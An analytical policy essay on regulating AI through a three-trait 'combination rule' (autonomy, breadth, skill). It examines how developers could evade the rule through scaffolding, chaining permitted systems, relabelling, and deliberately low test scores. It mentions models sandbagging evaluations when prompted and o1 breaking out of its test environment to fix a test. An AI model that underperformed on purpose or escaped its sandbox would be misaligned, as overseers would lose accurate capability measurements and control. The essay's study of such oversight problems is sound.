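A developer could escape a combination rule by adding the missing trait after approval, by dividing work among several permitted systems, by scoring low on the tests, or by changing what the law counts as one model. No government has adopted such a rule, so nobody has had a reason to try. The evidence therefore comes from ordinary product development and from compute thresholds, which face some of the same problems.

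### Adding autonomy after approval

An agency might approve a broad and highly skilled model as passive because it only answers questions. The developer or a customer could then turn it into an agent by adding scaffolding or training it further.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews additions made to AI models after their original training. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the original model would have needed to reach the same score. Most additions gave a gain of more than 5 times, and some more than 20. Training a model to use a web browser took about 0.01% of its original training compute and gave a gain of at least 13 times on a question-answering test. LATS, an agent scaffold, required no training and gave a gain of more than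 10 times on a programming test, though it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. These gains apply to particular tests, and Davidson and colleagues derived them from other people's experiments.

Later results are mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the best available scaffolds with a very basic one on software tasks. The best scaffolds' advantage in average success rate peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and has since narrowed. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) shows a similar pattern. GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of a set of programming tasks depending on its scaffold, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%.

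*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a larger effect on questions that require web browsing and reading files. The choice among three scaffolds changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by up to 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether three models solved 642 programming tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found that the companies' own coding scaffolds did not beat METR's default ones. Scaffolds may matter more for cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that switching scaffolds sometimes cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100.

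All these recent studies compare one scaffold with another, but a passive model starts with none. The simplest scaffold in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gave the model only a command line and did about as well as the more elaborate ones. This is a problem for a regulator because it means a customer needs very little software to turn a capable model into an agent.

A developer might hope to keep a model passive by leaving out the training that prepares it for agent work. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, tested models that had been through pretraining only. They added a light scaffold, consisting of a simple prompt and software that tolerates badly formatted commands. These are the average success rates for eight such models:

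| Test | One attempt, without the scaffold | One attempt, with it | Any of 32 attempts, without it | Any of 32 attempts, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (using software tools) | 5.6% | 15.6% | 15.2% | 49.1% |
| WebShop (shopping online) | 6.3% | 9.7% | 39.5% | 49.2% |
| ACEBench (using software tools) | 44.2% | 42.6% | 89.3% | 87.7% |

Models without agent training usually fail on any one attempt at a task, but someone who can recognise a success can keep trying. Given 128 attempts at each WebShop task, the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 4 31B solved over 85% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the finished version. Oh and colleagues turned off the finished models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. Even so, leaving out agent training does not prevent a model from being used as an agent.

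A customer can add some autonomy to a model for almost nothing, but may have to spend a good deal to match the best agents. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts all training after the pretraining stages at less than 0.2% of total chip-hours. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's budget for reinforcement learning alone exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining.

### Limits that a user can remove

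Export regulators have dealt with a similar problem by considering whether the buyer can undo a product's limits. The control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, has long exempted encryption products that anybody can buy in a shop or online. The conditions include that their cryptographic functionality "cannot easily be changed by the user" and that the user can install the product without substantial help from the supplier. Governments therefore don't have to license every phone, but they can still control a kit that lets buyers add their own cipher.

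The same list has long exempted many thermal cameras that record no more than 9 frames a second. Such a camera can find a heat leak in a house but is poor at following a fast-moving target. The exemption depends on the camera's *maximum* frame rate, so using a slow setting on a fast camera should not qualify it. For some other low-resolution cameras, the list explicitly requires a design that users are not meant to modify.

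An AI rule could likewise give a developer credit only for limits that customers cannot easily remove. Nvidia's A800 would have met this condition, since buyers could not program it to exceed its transfer rate. A model that anyone can download would not, because whoever runs it controls all the software around it.

Aguirre takes this approach in his safe harbour for passive systems, with the words "even under modest modification". But scaffolding leaves the model unchanged, so a developer could argue that it is not a modification. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had better wording. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the bill's definition of a derivative included a copy of a covered model "combined with other software".

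Words such as "easily" and "modest" create uncertainty. An encryption supplier can inspect its own product to see whether the cipher can be changed, but an AI developer would have to predict what thousands of programmers might build around its model.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

If a customer adds the missing trait, the law must also specify who is responsible for the result. In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the main indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

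If a developer modifying a model cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed threshold applies. According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

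A few modifiers are well above it. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to additional training, which is about 5.7 times the compute used for the original model (0.85 ÷ 0.15). A regulator might not always know that one model was built on another. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor launched the previous version of Composer without naming Kimi, and that the link came out only after Kimi employees investigated. A co-founder of Cursor called the omission a mistake.

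A threshold of one third of the original training compute is a poor test for added autonomy. Scaffolding uses no training compute, and a customer that used 10% of the original compute for reinforcement learning could produce a much better agent while staying far below the threshold. If the Commission noticed the change, it could still find it significant, because the compute figure is only indicative.

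Orrick notes that any later training by the original developer belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. This sensibly keeps the developer responsible, but under a combination rule the developer could argue that an approval for the passive version also covers the later agent. The law should therefore tie each approval to one version and one set of tools, as in the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose.

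A better rule for modifiers would make anyone who pushes a system past the threshold for a trait responsible for that system, however much compute they used. That would burden small companies that write scaffolding and cannot afford to test for autonomy. The original developer could help by testing its model with several standard scaffolds, so that customers who used only those would not need to run their own tests.

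### Combining permitted systems

Aguirre recommends building large systems from limited parts, and cites researcher Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services" model. In this 2019 proposal, AI consists of many services that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a circuit and another might test it. Some services would help develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost any task, although no single service would need broad abilities or long-term goals. People would choose the tasks and decide what to do with the results.

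This structure has safety advantages. People can inspect what passes from one service to the next, and a service that stops after each task has little opportunity to carry out a plan of its own. Aguirre writes that no component would be close to AGI and that "only the composite system as a whole" would be broad and highly capable, while under strict human control.

But an agency that scored each service separately would find that each was a narrow, skilled program with only one strong trait. If a company then replaced the people assigning the tasks with a coordinating program, the collection would have all three traits, even though no individual service had moved up a tier. Buyers of computers got around export thresholds in a similar way, by joining permitted machines into clusters.

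A developer could escape the rule by connecting two permitted systems. Suppose a company connects a passive model that has expert skill in many fields to a broad, autonomous agent of ordinary skill. The agent does the work and queries the passive model whenever it gets stuck. Each system has only two strong traits, so the rule permits both, but together they may work much like a restricted system.

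Starace's experiment offers some evidence that dividing the work can help. One scaffold split each question among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude models did better with this scaffold than with a single loop, but the Google and OpenAI models did not. The same model played all three roles, so the result does not show that several weaker systems can equal a stronger one. The single loop also had somewhat different tools.

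Aguirre's compute caps already cover linked models, because the total for any output includes the training compute of every model that contributed to it. Six separately trained models of 2 × 10^26 FLOP each would count as 1.2 × 10^27, which is over the cap of 10^27. However, the count stops wherever a person has made "a significant change to the input", so a company could try to keep earlier models out of the total by having employees edit their outputs before the next model receives them. Running ten copies of one model would also not raise the training total, although the copies would count towards the cap on operating speed.

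His definitions of the three traits have no equivalent provision for linked systems. A legislature could add one by defining a system as all the models and software that one party connects to do a job, and requiring tests of the whole system. The definition needs the limit to one party because an agent may use a search engine, a bank's website and other companies' agents, which would otherwise all count as part of one enormous system. However, users could still assemble a restricted system from separate products.

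Testing the whole collection could also penalise Drexler's design, which is safer than a single agent with the same abilities. The agency would need to check whether people really control the collection. As with a single agent, it could switch off the human approvals and see whether the work still gets done. If it does, the collection should count as autonomous unless outside controls prevent the owner or a customer from removing the approvals.

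### Scoring low on the tests

Testers can easily underestimate a system even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks when researchers put little effort into improving its performance, and 62.2% when they put in more. A developer that wanted a low score could test the system with only a basic scaffold.

A developer could also make its model fail tests on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes sandbag, or strategically underperform, when a prompt tells them to. By the end of 2025, it had seen no evidence of models trying this without being prompted. That is somewhat reassuring about the models but less so about developers, because they can give their models such prompts.

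Independent testers should try several scaffolds and use the best result, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest for measuring a system's maximum ability. Testers should also see earlier versions of the model. In an experiment by Oh and colleagues, the finished Gemma 4 31B failed all 128 attempts on 44% of the WebShop tasks, while the pretrained version did so on only 12.4%. An agency that tested only the finished model would have missed abilities that the earlier version had.

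A short period of training on similar tasks may reveal a model's hidden abilities. But training can also teach the model new abilities, and testers may be unable to tell which ones it already had. They could then restrict the model for an ability they gave it.

Thorough testing is expensive. Starace's plan called for 1,251 runs per model to cover only 139 questions, because each question needed three attempts with each of three scaffolds. Developers would also have to give outsiders access to their most valuable files. A cheaper safeguard is to require developers to hand over their own best internal results and penalize them for hiding any. Regulators could also set the threshold below the dangerous level, leaving a margin that Davidson and colleagues call a "safety buffer". This would allow for poor tests but would restrict some harmless systems.

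### Splitting or relabelling the model

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways to improve a model without crossing a training-compute threshold. They analysed the EU AI Act and a US executive order that the government has since rescinded:

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Training a finished model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once this reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
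| Using an existing model to help train a new one | Up to 10 times less training compute | Allow for the saving when applying the threshold |
| Enlarging a trained model and continuing its training | 20% to 76% less training compute | Allow for the saving when applying the threshold |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to run the model | About 100 times less training compute | Take operating compute into account |

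A model that would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch would need only 3 × 10^25, well below California's threshold, if its developer made a tenfold saving by reusing an older model. A regulator could correct for this by multiplying the declared figure by ten, but that would be unfair to developers that saved less. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

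A combination rule is much less vulnerable to these techniques, because it tests what the finished system can do, however its developer trained it. The techniques would still help a developer stay below Aguirre's compute caps or qualify for his safe harbour for small systems. The last technique could also defeat the trait tests if testers gave a model less time to work on each problem than customers do.

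Relabelling is a bigger threat to the trait rule. A company could sell one general model as twenty narrow products, with instructions that confine one to tax law and another to cooking. The rule should therefore classify the underlying model without those instructions. SB 1047's list of derivatives would help too. It included unmodified copies and copies with only a little further training, so a new name would not have changed a model's status.

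Such a list could impose heavy duties on thousands of companies that just put a new interface on somebody else's model. A legislature could avoid this by placing most duties on the model's developer and requiring the other companies only to disclose which model they use. This requirement would also have revealed the origin of Cursor's model from the start.

### Whether "easily made to" exempts any broad and skilled model

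A prompt and a single tool can be enough to turn a model into an agent, so almost any broad and skilled model that people can download would count as autonomous under Aguirre's definition. For downloadable models, the rule would in effect have only two conditions, breadth and skill.

A model that stays on its developer's servers has a better chance of counting as passive. The developer could block automated requests and limit how long a customer can keep the model working on one task. These limits would have to be strict, because customers can write programs that imitate a person typing. They would also do little to help the developer if "easily" referred to what the developer could do, since it can remove its own limits.

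Some models may also be poor agents despite their knowledge, as the results from Guo and colleagues suggest. A developer could claim the exemption for such a model, but only after testers had seriously tried to turn it into an agent.

The law could define "easily" by setting a budget for that attempt, such as one month of a skilled engineer's time and 1% of the model's original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1% is 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 25,000 chips that performs 10^19 operations a second would need about 28 hours for this, while a server with eight of the same chips would need about ten years. A fair budget would depend on who can get the model. Testers could use a small budget if only small customers can train the model further, but they should assume that somebody with a large cluster will get it if anyone can download it.

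## Whether systems with only two traits are safe enough to permit

Some of the two-trait systems that a combination rule permits could do great harm even if nobody evades the rule. Aguirre thinks governments can probably manage such tools as long as the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. Several models have since passed that level, and only the compute caps in his plan would stop a passive system from becoming more skilled.

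### Broad and skilled, but passive

The Future of Life Institute would put a chat assistant built on o3 in this group. The worst plausible harm is that such a system helps somebody build a weapon that kills a great many people. Aguirre points out that a rich criminal can already try to hire a team of chemists, but has to find people who are both capable and willing to break the law. An AI adviser could supply the expertise without the criminal having to find willing experts. Its lack of autonomy gives little protection, because the criminal carries out the plan.

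A passive system can also have large effects through ordinary users. Gwern gives the example of Google Maps, which only suggests routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes traffic. An AI adviser that millions of people consulted about votes or investments would give its owner similar influence. The owner could also keep the best version for itself. A company that alone had expert advice on every subject would have a large advantage over its rivals and regulators.

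Lighter rules would need to control who can use the system and which subjects it will help with, and require the developer to protect its parameters from theft. These controls fail once a developer publishes the parameters, and Aguirre tells regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can.

The owner's power is harder to regulate. Under the proposal, authorities approve a two-trait system before deployment, so this requirement would cover a company's own use of a model only if the legislature counted that use as deployment. *Keep the Future Human* also suggests publicly owned developers, and AI assistants with a duty to put their users' interests first.

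### Skilled and autonomous, but narrow

A drone that picks and attacks its own targets can be highly skilled at that one task. The worst plausible harm is a mass attack that hits the wrong people or starts a war before any commander can stop it. Human supervision may not prevent this. Gwern reports that the US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the pressure is leading pilots to approve decisions without scrutiny.

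The EU AI Act exempts military AI, and a combination rule with the same exemption would not cover these drones. Governments would have to regulate them as weapons, with rules on who authorises an attack and how far and how long a drone may operate alone.

Trading programs are less deadly, but they can also act too fast for people to supervise. In 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in less than an hour. Gwern argues that no high-speed trading firm can have many people checking its decisions and stay profitable. The most useful rule here would be an automatic one, such as stopping the program when its losses reach a set limit.

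Some hacking tools also belong in this group. Fuzzers, for example, find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that such tools have been "superhuman" at this for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders had an advantage because they had deeper access to their own systems.

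This is good evidence that governments can leave some highly capable narrow tools alone. But a person usually has to turn the flaw a fuzzer finds into an attack. A narrow AI tool that also broke into the system and then spread to others would be far more dangerous, and the institute's rule would still put it in tier 2.

### Broad and autonomous, but less skilled

In 2025, the agent Manus could attempt almost any freelance project without help, but it rarely matched professionals' work. A single agent like this mostly endangers its own user, but large numbers of them could do much more damage. For example, an agent that succeeds at fraud one hundredth as often as a skilled swindler will cheat as many people if it holds a hundred times as many conversations.

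Wide deployment also multiplies accidents. Suppose an agent runs on a billion devices, takes ten actions a day on each, and deletes something important once in every ten million actions. It would cause 1,000 such deletions a day. A faulty update would be worse, because every copy could make the same mistake at once. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a similar case, in which an agent that controls almost every consumer device causes catastrophic data loss. They regard that concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident.

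Lighter rules would have to limit how fast the number of copies grows, and require developers to release updates in stages and make actions reversible where possible. Testing one copy cannot reveal these dangers. Smith and Leiss's CASX scheme handles this group better than the three-trait scheme does, because it counts scale as a separate factor.

### A list of dangerous abilities

The usual way to deal with the worst two-trait systems is to keep a separate list of dangerous abilities and apply strict rules to any system that has one, whatever its other traits. Aguirre suggests this in a footnote, saying that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

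Moving an AI virology adviser up to tier 3 would impose some irrelevant duties, such as having a kill switch. A kill switch protects people from a system that acts by itself, but the adviser does harm when somebody follows its advice. A listed ability should therefore carry its own duties, such as screening users and blocking dangerous requests.

A legislature would also have to decide how long to make the list. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) use eight categories of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. They warn that a narrow focus on the advanced abilities of leading models can distract regulators from smaller, specialised tools. But if the list included every harm a general model might cause, nearly every general model would qualify, and the combination rule would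 barely distinguish between them.

AI companies already use such lists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains what Critical means for hacking. These are the main thresholds:

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | What the company requires |
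|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Give significant help to people with basic technical training | Filters on dangerous requests, limits on who can bypass them, and security against theft |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace scarce experts for a well-funded team | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
| OpenAI, High | Varies by field | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical for hacking | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | Safeguards during development as well |

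Neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds mentions autonomy, so they cover systems that only give advice. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking combines skill and autonomy in one field. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical. The earlier GPT-5.6 models could find flaws and parts of attacks, but OpenAI did not rate them Critical because they could not complete attacks on well-defended targets alone.

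### How Anthropic tested Mythos Preview

In tests of Claude Mythos Preview published in April 2026, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate the model's help with biological and chemical weapons from 0 to 4. A median of 2 would be a meaningful sign that the model had reached the level for known weapons, and the median was 2. For new weapons, the sign would be a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and none of them gave a 4.

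In another test, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise had up to 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of error, any of which would make the procedure fail. Biologists with Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

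Anthropic applied its protections for known weapons and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for new ones. It admitted it was hard to be confident about the lower threshold. A company's decision still depends on how it interprets the tests, even though these thresholds sound precise.

Meeting a threshold also does little good if the safeguards are not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off in contractors' chats for eleven months.

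### How much work the list does

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the company gave it to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large firms for defensive security work, along with about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software.

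But Anthropic's list has no threshold for hacking, and the company said its policy had not required the restriction. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a later Anthropic report, points out that the later report still had no separate chapter on hacking, although hacking prompted more of the changes than any other danger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough.

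The institute's rule would probably have put Mythos Preview in tier 3, because the model was broad, highly skilled and able to work alone. This is the best argument for keeping a combination rule alongside a list, because the rule can cover a dangerous general agent even if nobody has listed what it can do.

For weapons advice, the list provides nearly all the protection, since a passive model is enough to cause the harm. The list would also have to cover narrow hacking tools. The combination rule matters most for general agents that people might lose control of, but even there Anthropic's list overlaps with it. One entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Neither the list nor the rule does much about large numbers of mediocre agents or about the power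 of a model's owner.

Regulators can list an ability without banning the models that have it. In June, Anthropic released the next model of this class in two forms, Fable 5 with safeguards for everyone and Mythos 5 with some of them lifted for a small group of defenders. The safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra widely, with stronger protections. If safeguards like these work, a list affects most users very little, whereas the institute's tier 3 would keep the same models from everyone until their developers could prove them safe.

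Companies can also change their own lists. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, the company has presented its most ambitious safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

### Whether tools can deliver almost all the benefits

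Aguirre claims that tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues that physics and medicine already have researchers, so they need better instruments. He also cites economic modelling in which wages rise as AI automates more parts of each job, then collapse once it can do nearly all of them. If the modelling is right, workers might be better off with tools than with agents that could replace them.

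The only figure Aguirre offers comes from the economist Michael Webb, who thought that the models of GPT-4's time could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". This is a guess, and it does not support Aguirre's claim about tools, because Webb imagined a halt only to larger models. Developers could still improve the models they had, which could include turning them into agents.

Gwern's case for agents starts with speed. If a person's checks take up half the time a trading program needs to make a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on autonomy would slow a system down.

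Suppose a biology project takes 100 days, with 50 for laboratory experiments, 20 for human decisions and 30 for analysis and writing. A software project also takes 100 days, with 20 for human decisions and 80 for programming. A tool does the analysis, writing and programming 50 times as fast. An agent makes the decisions 50 times as fast, but neither can speed up the experiments.

| Project | With a tool | With an agent |
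|---|---|---|
| Biology | 71 days | 51 days |
| Software | 22 days | 2 days |

The agent saves about 20 days more than the tool in both cases. With the tool instead of the agent, the biologists would take about 1.4 times as long, which they might accept for the sake of safety. The programmers would take nearly 11 times as long, and a competitor with an agent could easily put them out of business. So Aguirre's claim is fairly plausible for medicine, where experiments and trials take so much of the time, but much less so for software.

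This calculation assumes that the agent decides as well as the people do. Gwern thinks the human contribution shrinks as AI improves, and uses chess as an example. When players first teamed up with chess programs, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors. Today, people mostly help by preparing openings.

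The virology test gives some support to this view. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols without a biologist, and these averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than the 4.3 for biologists who used the model. The samples were small, but the biologists do not seem to have added much.

When Anthropic asked for plans for a biological catastrophe, experts consistently produced largely feasible ones, but every plan from the model alone or from biologists it assisted had critical flaws. The model made plans too complicated and often failed to challenge bad assumptions. Science may therefore lose little for now if experts keep making the decisions, but that could change as models' judgement improves.

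A limit on autonomy would also rule out some successful collaborations between people and AI. Fable 5.2 produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by doing the detailed work on ideas that mathematicians had supplied decades earlier. This work would have been much slower if someone had needed to approve every step.

Aguirre's best reply is that people can still build AGI later, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. He writes that "almost everyone" would still benefit. But about 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay could exclude up to 600 million. That would be a heavy loss if AGI would have saved many of them, but a real chance of losing everybody is worse.

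### Whether two traits are already too many

Some critics think even passive systems are too dangerous to permit. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers cannot keep AI docile just by wanting to, because training a system to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The best reply is that the rule depends on what a system does, so a model that began to act like this would no longer count as passive. But a regulator would have to notice the behaviour before it did any damage. Designs such as Scientist AI might avoid the problem, if they work.

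*Tools want to become agents* raises a problem with passive planners. If someone asks for the best way to reach a goal, the best plan may be to put the AI itself in charge, because it may be the most effective resource available. A user could refuse to follow such a plan, and a developer could forbid plans that give the system more power. But Gwern expects people to check the system's answers less and less as they come to trust it, which would weaken these defences.

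*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that good passive planners would make the first powerful agents more dangerous, because anyone who built an agent could immediately use the planning ability already developed. It considers speeding up research on agents and slowing down work on planners, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. That suggestion is out of date now that capable agents are common, but the worry about stored-up planning ability is still reasonable, and is a good argument for combining the trait rule with a limit on how powerful passive systems may become.

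### Whether the limit would cost more than it protects

Narayanan and Kapoor object to strict limits for nearly the opposite reason. They think that restricting powerful models burdens companies that have done nothing wrong, deprives the public of useful tools and works for only a few months before others catch up. Nuclear controls can rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but anyone can learn the main techniques for building AI. They also recall that the US once tried to restrict encryption software, which later became essential for online shopping and banking.

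They would rather make society harder to attack, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people to report software flaws. Rules on the model itself cannot prevent every harm, because whether an action is harmful often depends on context. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or for a scam, but an email filter may catch the scam whoever wrote it.

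This is a strong argument against relying on the list alone, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* agrees that the advantage is short-lived, since it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The argument is weaker against limits on general agents, where the main fear is that people will lose control. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control speculative, and expect that an AI system will have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with serious decisions. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave agents enough access to take unauthorised actions before showing that the agents would stay within their limits.

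A delay of a few months can also be valuable if defenders use it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that governments have invested little in protecting them. They accept that restricting advanced systems might help in the short run, and they consider Project Glasswing important though insufficient. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

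## Who applies the definition and how it is revised

A combination rule needs somebody to decide which systems have all three traits, and somebody with the power to change the definition as AI improves. Classifying systems is harder than under a compute threshold, because a developer can estimate a system's training compute in advance but can measure its autonomy, breadth and skill only after training.

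### When each fact becomes known

Take an invented general model that a developer plans in January and releases in December:

| Month | Event | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January | The developer plans the training run | An estimate of training compute |
| June | Pretraining ends | Pretraining loss, and a rough forecast of breadth and skill |
| September | Reinforcement learning ends | The first useful tests of all three traits |
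| October | Employees start using the model as an agent | Logs of what it does without asking |
| December | The developer releases it | Reports from customers |
| February | Customers build better scaffolding | The model's autonomy with other people's tools |

A regulator that decided in January could stop a dangerous model before it existed, but would have to rely on a forecast. By December the evidence would be much better, but the developer would have spent its money and its employees would have been using the model for two months. A regulator that waited for release would also miss models that companies only use in-house. Andrš (2026) writes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover some of these models, and warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

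The rule therefore needs at least two decisions, a provisional one before training and a firmer one before anyone uses the model for real work. The regulator must also be able to reopen the second decision, because scaffolding can make a model more autonomous after release.

### Who has to prove that a trait is missing

Test results will often be unclear, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a system counts as autonomous if it can complete at least half of all tasks of a certain length, and testers give it 40 of them. The testers can be 95% confident that it meets this threshold if it completes at least 26, and that it falls short if it completes 14 or fewer. If it completes 15 to 25, they can't be that confident either way, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

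If developers have to prove that a system lacks a trait, low test scores will not be enough, because the testers may have underestimated the system. Controls outside the model would be more convincing.

Lawmakers can choose among several procedures, which they can also combine:

| Procedure | Who decides | When | Who loses if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification | The developer | Whenever the law requires | The public |
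| Presumption with a right of rebuttal | The developer, then an agency | Before or during training | The developer |
| Prior licence | An agency | Before training, and again before release | The developer |
| Safe harbour tested in court | A judge or jury | After somebody has suffered harm | Usually the developer |

Self-classification is the cheapest option. California's SB 53 relies on developers to work out whether they have passed its compute and revenue thresholds, and exporters classify most of their own goods. This works fairly well when an inspector can repeat the calculation. But a developer testing for the three traits could choose the test conditions that gave the result it wanted. Self-classification is still a sensible first step if the developer must hand over all its results.

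### The EU's presumption

A developer can contest the EU AI Act's presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the procedure. If the developer in the example planned to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it would go like this:

1. The developer estimates the total before pretraining starts.
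2. It notifies the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and how it arrived at it.
3. It may add arguments that the model will not match the most advanced models. These can include forecast benchmark results, since the real ones do not exist yet.
4. The Commission accepts the arguments only if they are strong enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If it intends to reject them, it must first show the developer a draft decision and hear its reply.
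5. The developer has the duties of a systemic-risk model while it waits. If the Commission accepts its arguments, those duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

For a model below the threshold, the Commission itself has to show that the definition applies, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows a developer that disagrees to ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

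This procedure handles the timing problem well, because it uses compute to identify which developers must come forward first, then decides the result on evidence about capability. A combination rule could work the same way. A legislature might presume that a general model is strong in all three traits if the model passes a compute threshold, or if the developer's previous model was strong in all three. The second presumption would cover many of the efficient models that compute thresholds miss. The developer could then avoid the strictest rules by showing that the model lacked one of the traits.

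However, forecasts would be less reliable for autonomy than for skill. Developers can predict much about a model from smaller training runs, but autonomy depends heavily on later reinforcement learning and on scaffolding that may not exist yet. An agency could provisionally accept a forecast of low autonomy and require tests in September, before the developer's employees start using the model.

Under the EU procedure, the Commission does not accept a developer's safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because it considers that they only reduce a risk the model still poses. Under a combination rule with the same policy, most developers of broad and skilled models would have no way to show that their models lacked autonomy, so lawmakers would have to make an exception for outside controls that customers cannot remove.

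The Commission also treats "most advanced" as a level that changes over time, so a developer that wants an exemption has to compare its unfinished model with its rivals' best models, which keep improving during the training run. A fixed level for each trait would be easier to forecast against, but somebody would have to revise it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before then (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In April, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would probably pass the compute threshold in the following months (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).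 With even 20 such models, the unit would have fewer than two people for each. That may be enough to check developers' arguments, but not nearly enough to test every model for three traits with several kinds of scaffolding.

### Licences and courts

Under a licensing system, a developer cannot proceed until the agency approves. Aguirre would require a licence before training for systems with all three traits. Licensing is the safest procedure if the agency is competent, because nobody can build the system before the dispute is settled. It also places the greatest burden on harmless systems, which an understaffed agency could block just by being slow.

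The law can reduce that burden by specifying what happens when the agency misses a deadline. A developer that expects its system to have only two of the three traits could go ahead unless the agency objected within, say, 30 days, but one that expects all three would have to keep waiting for the agency's decision.

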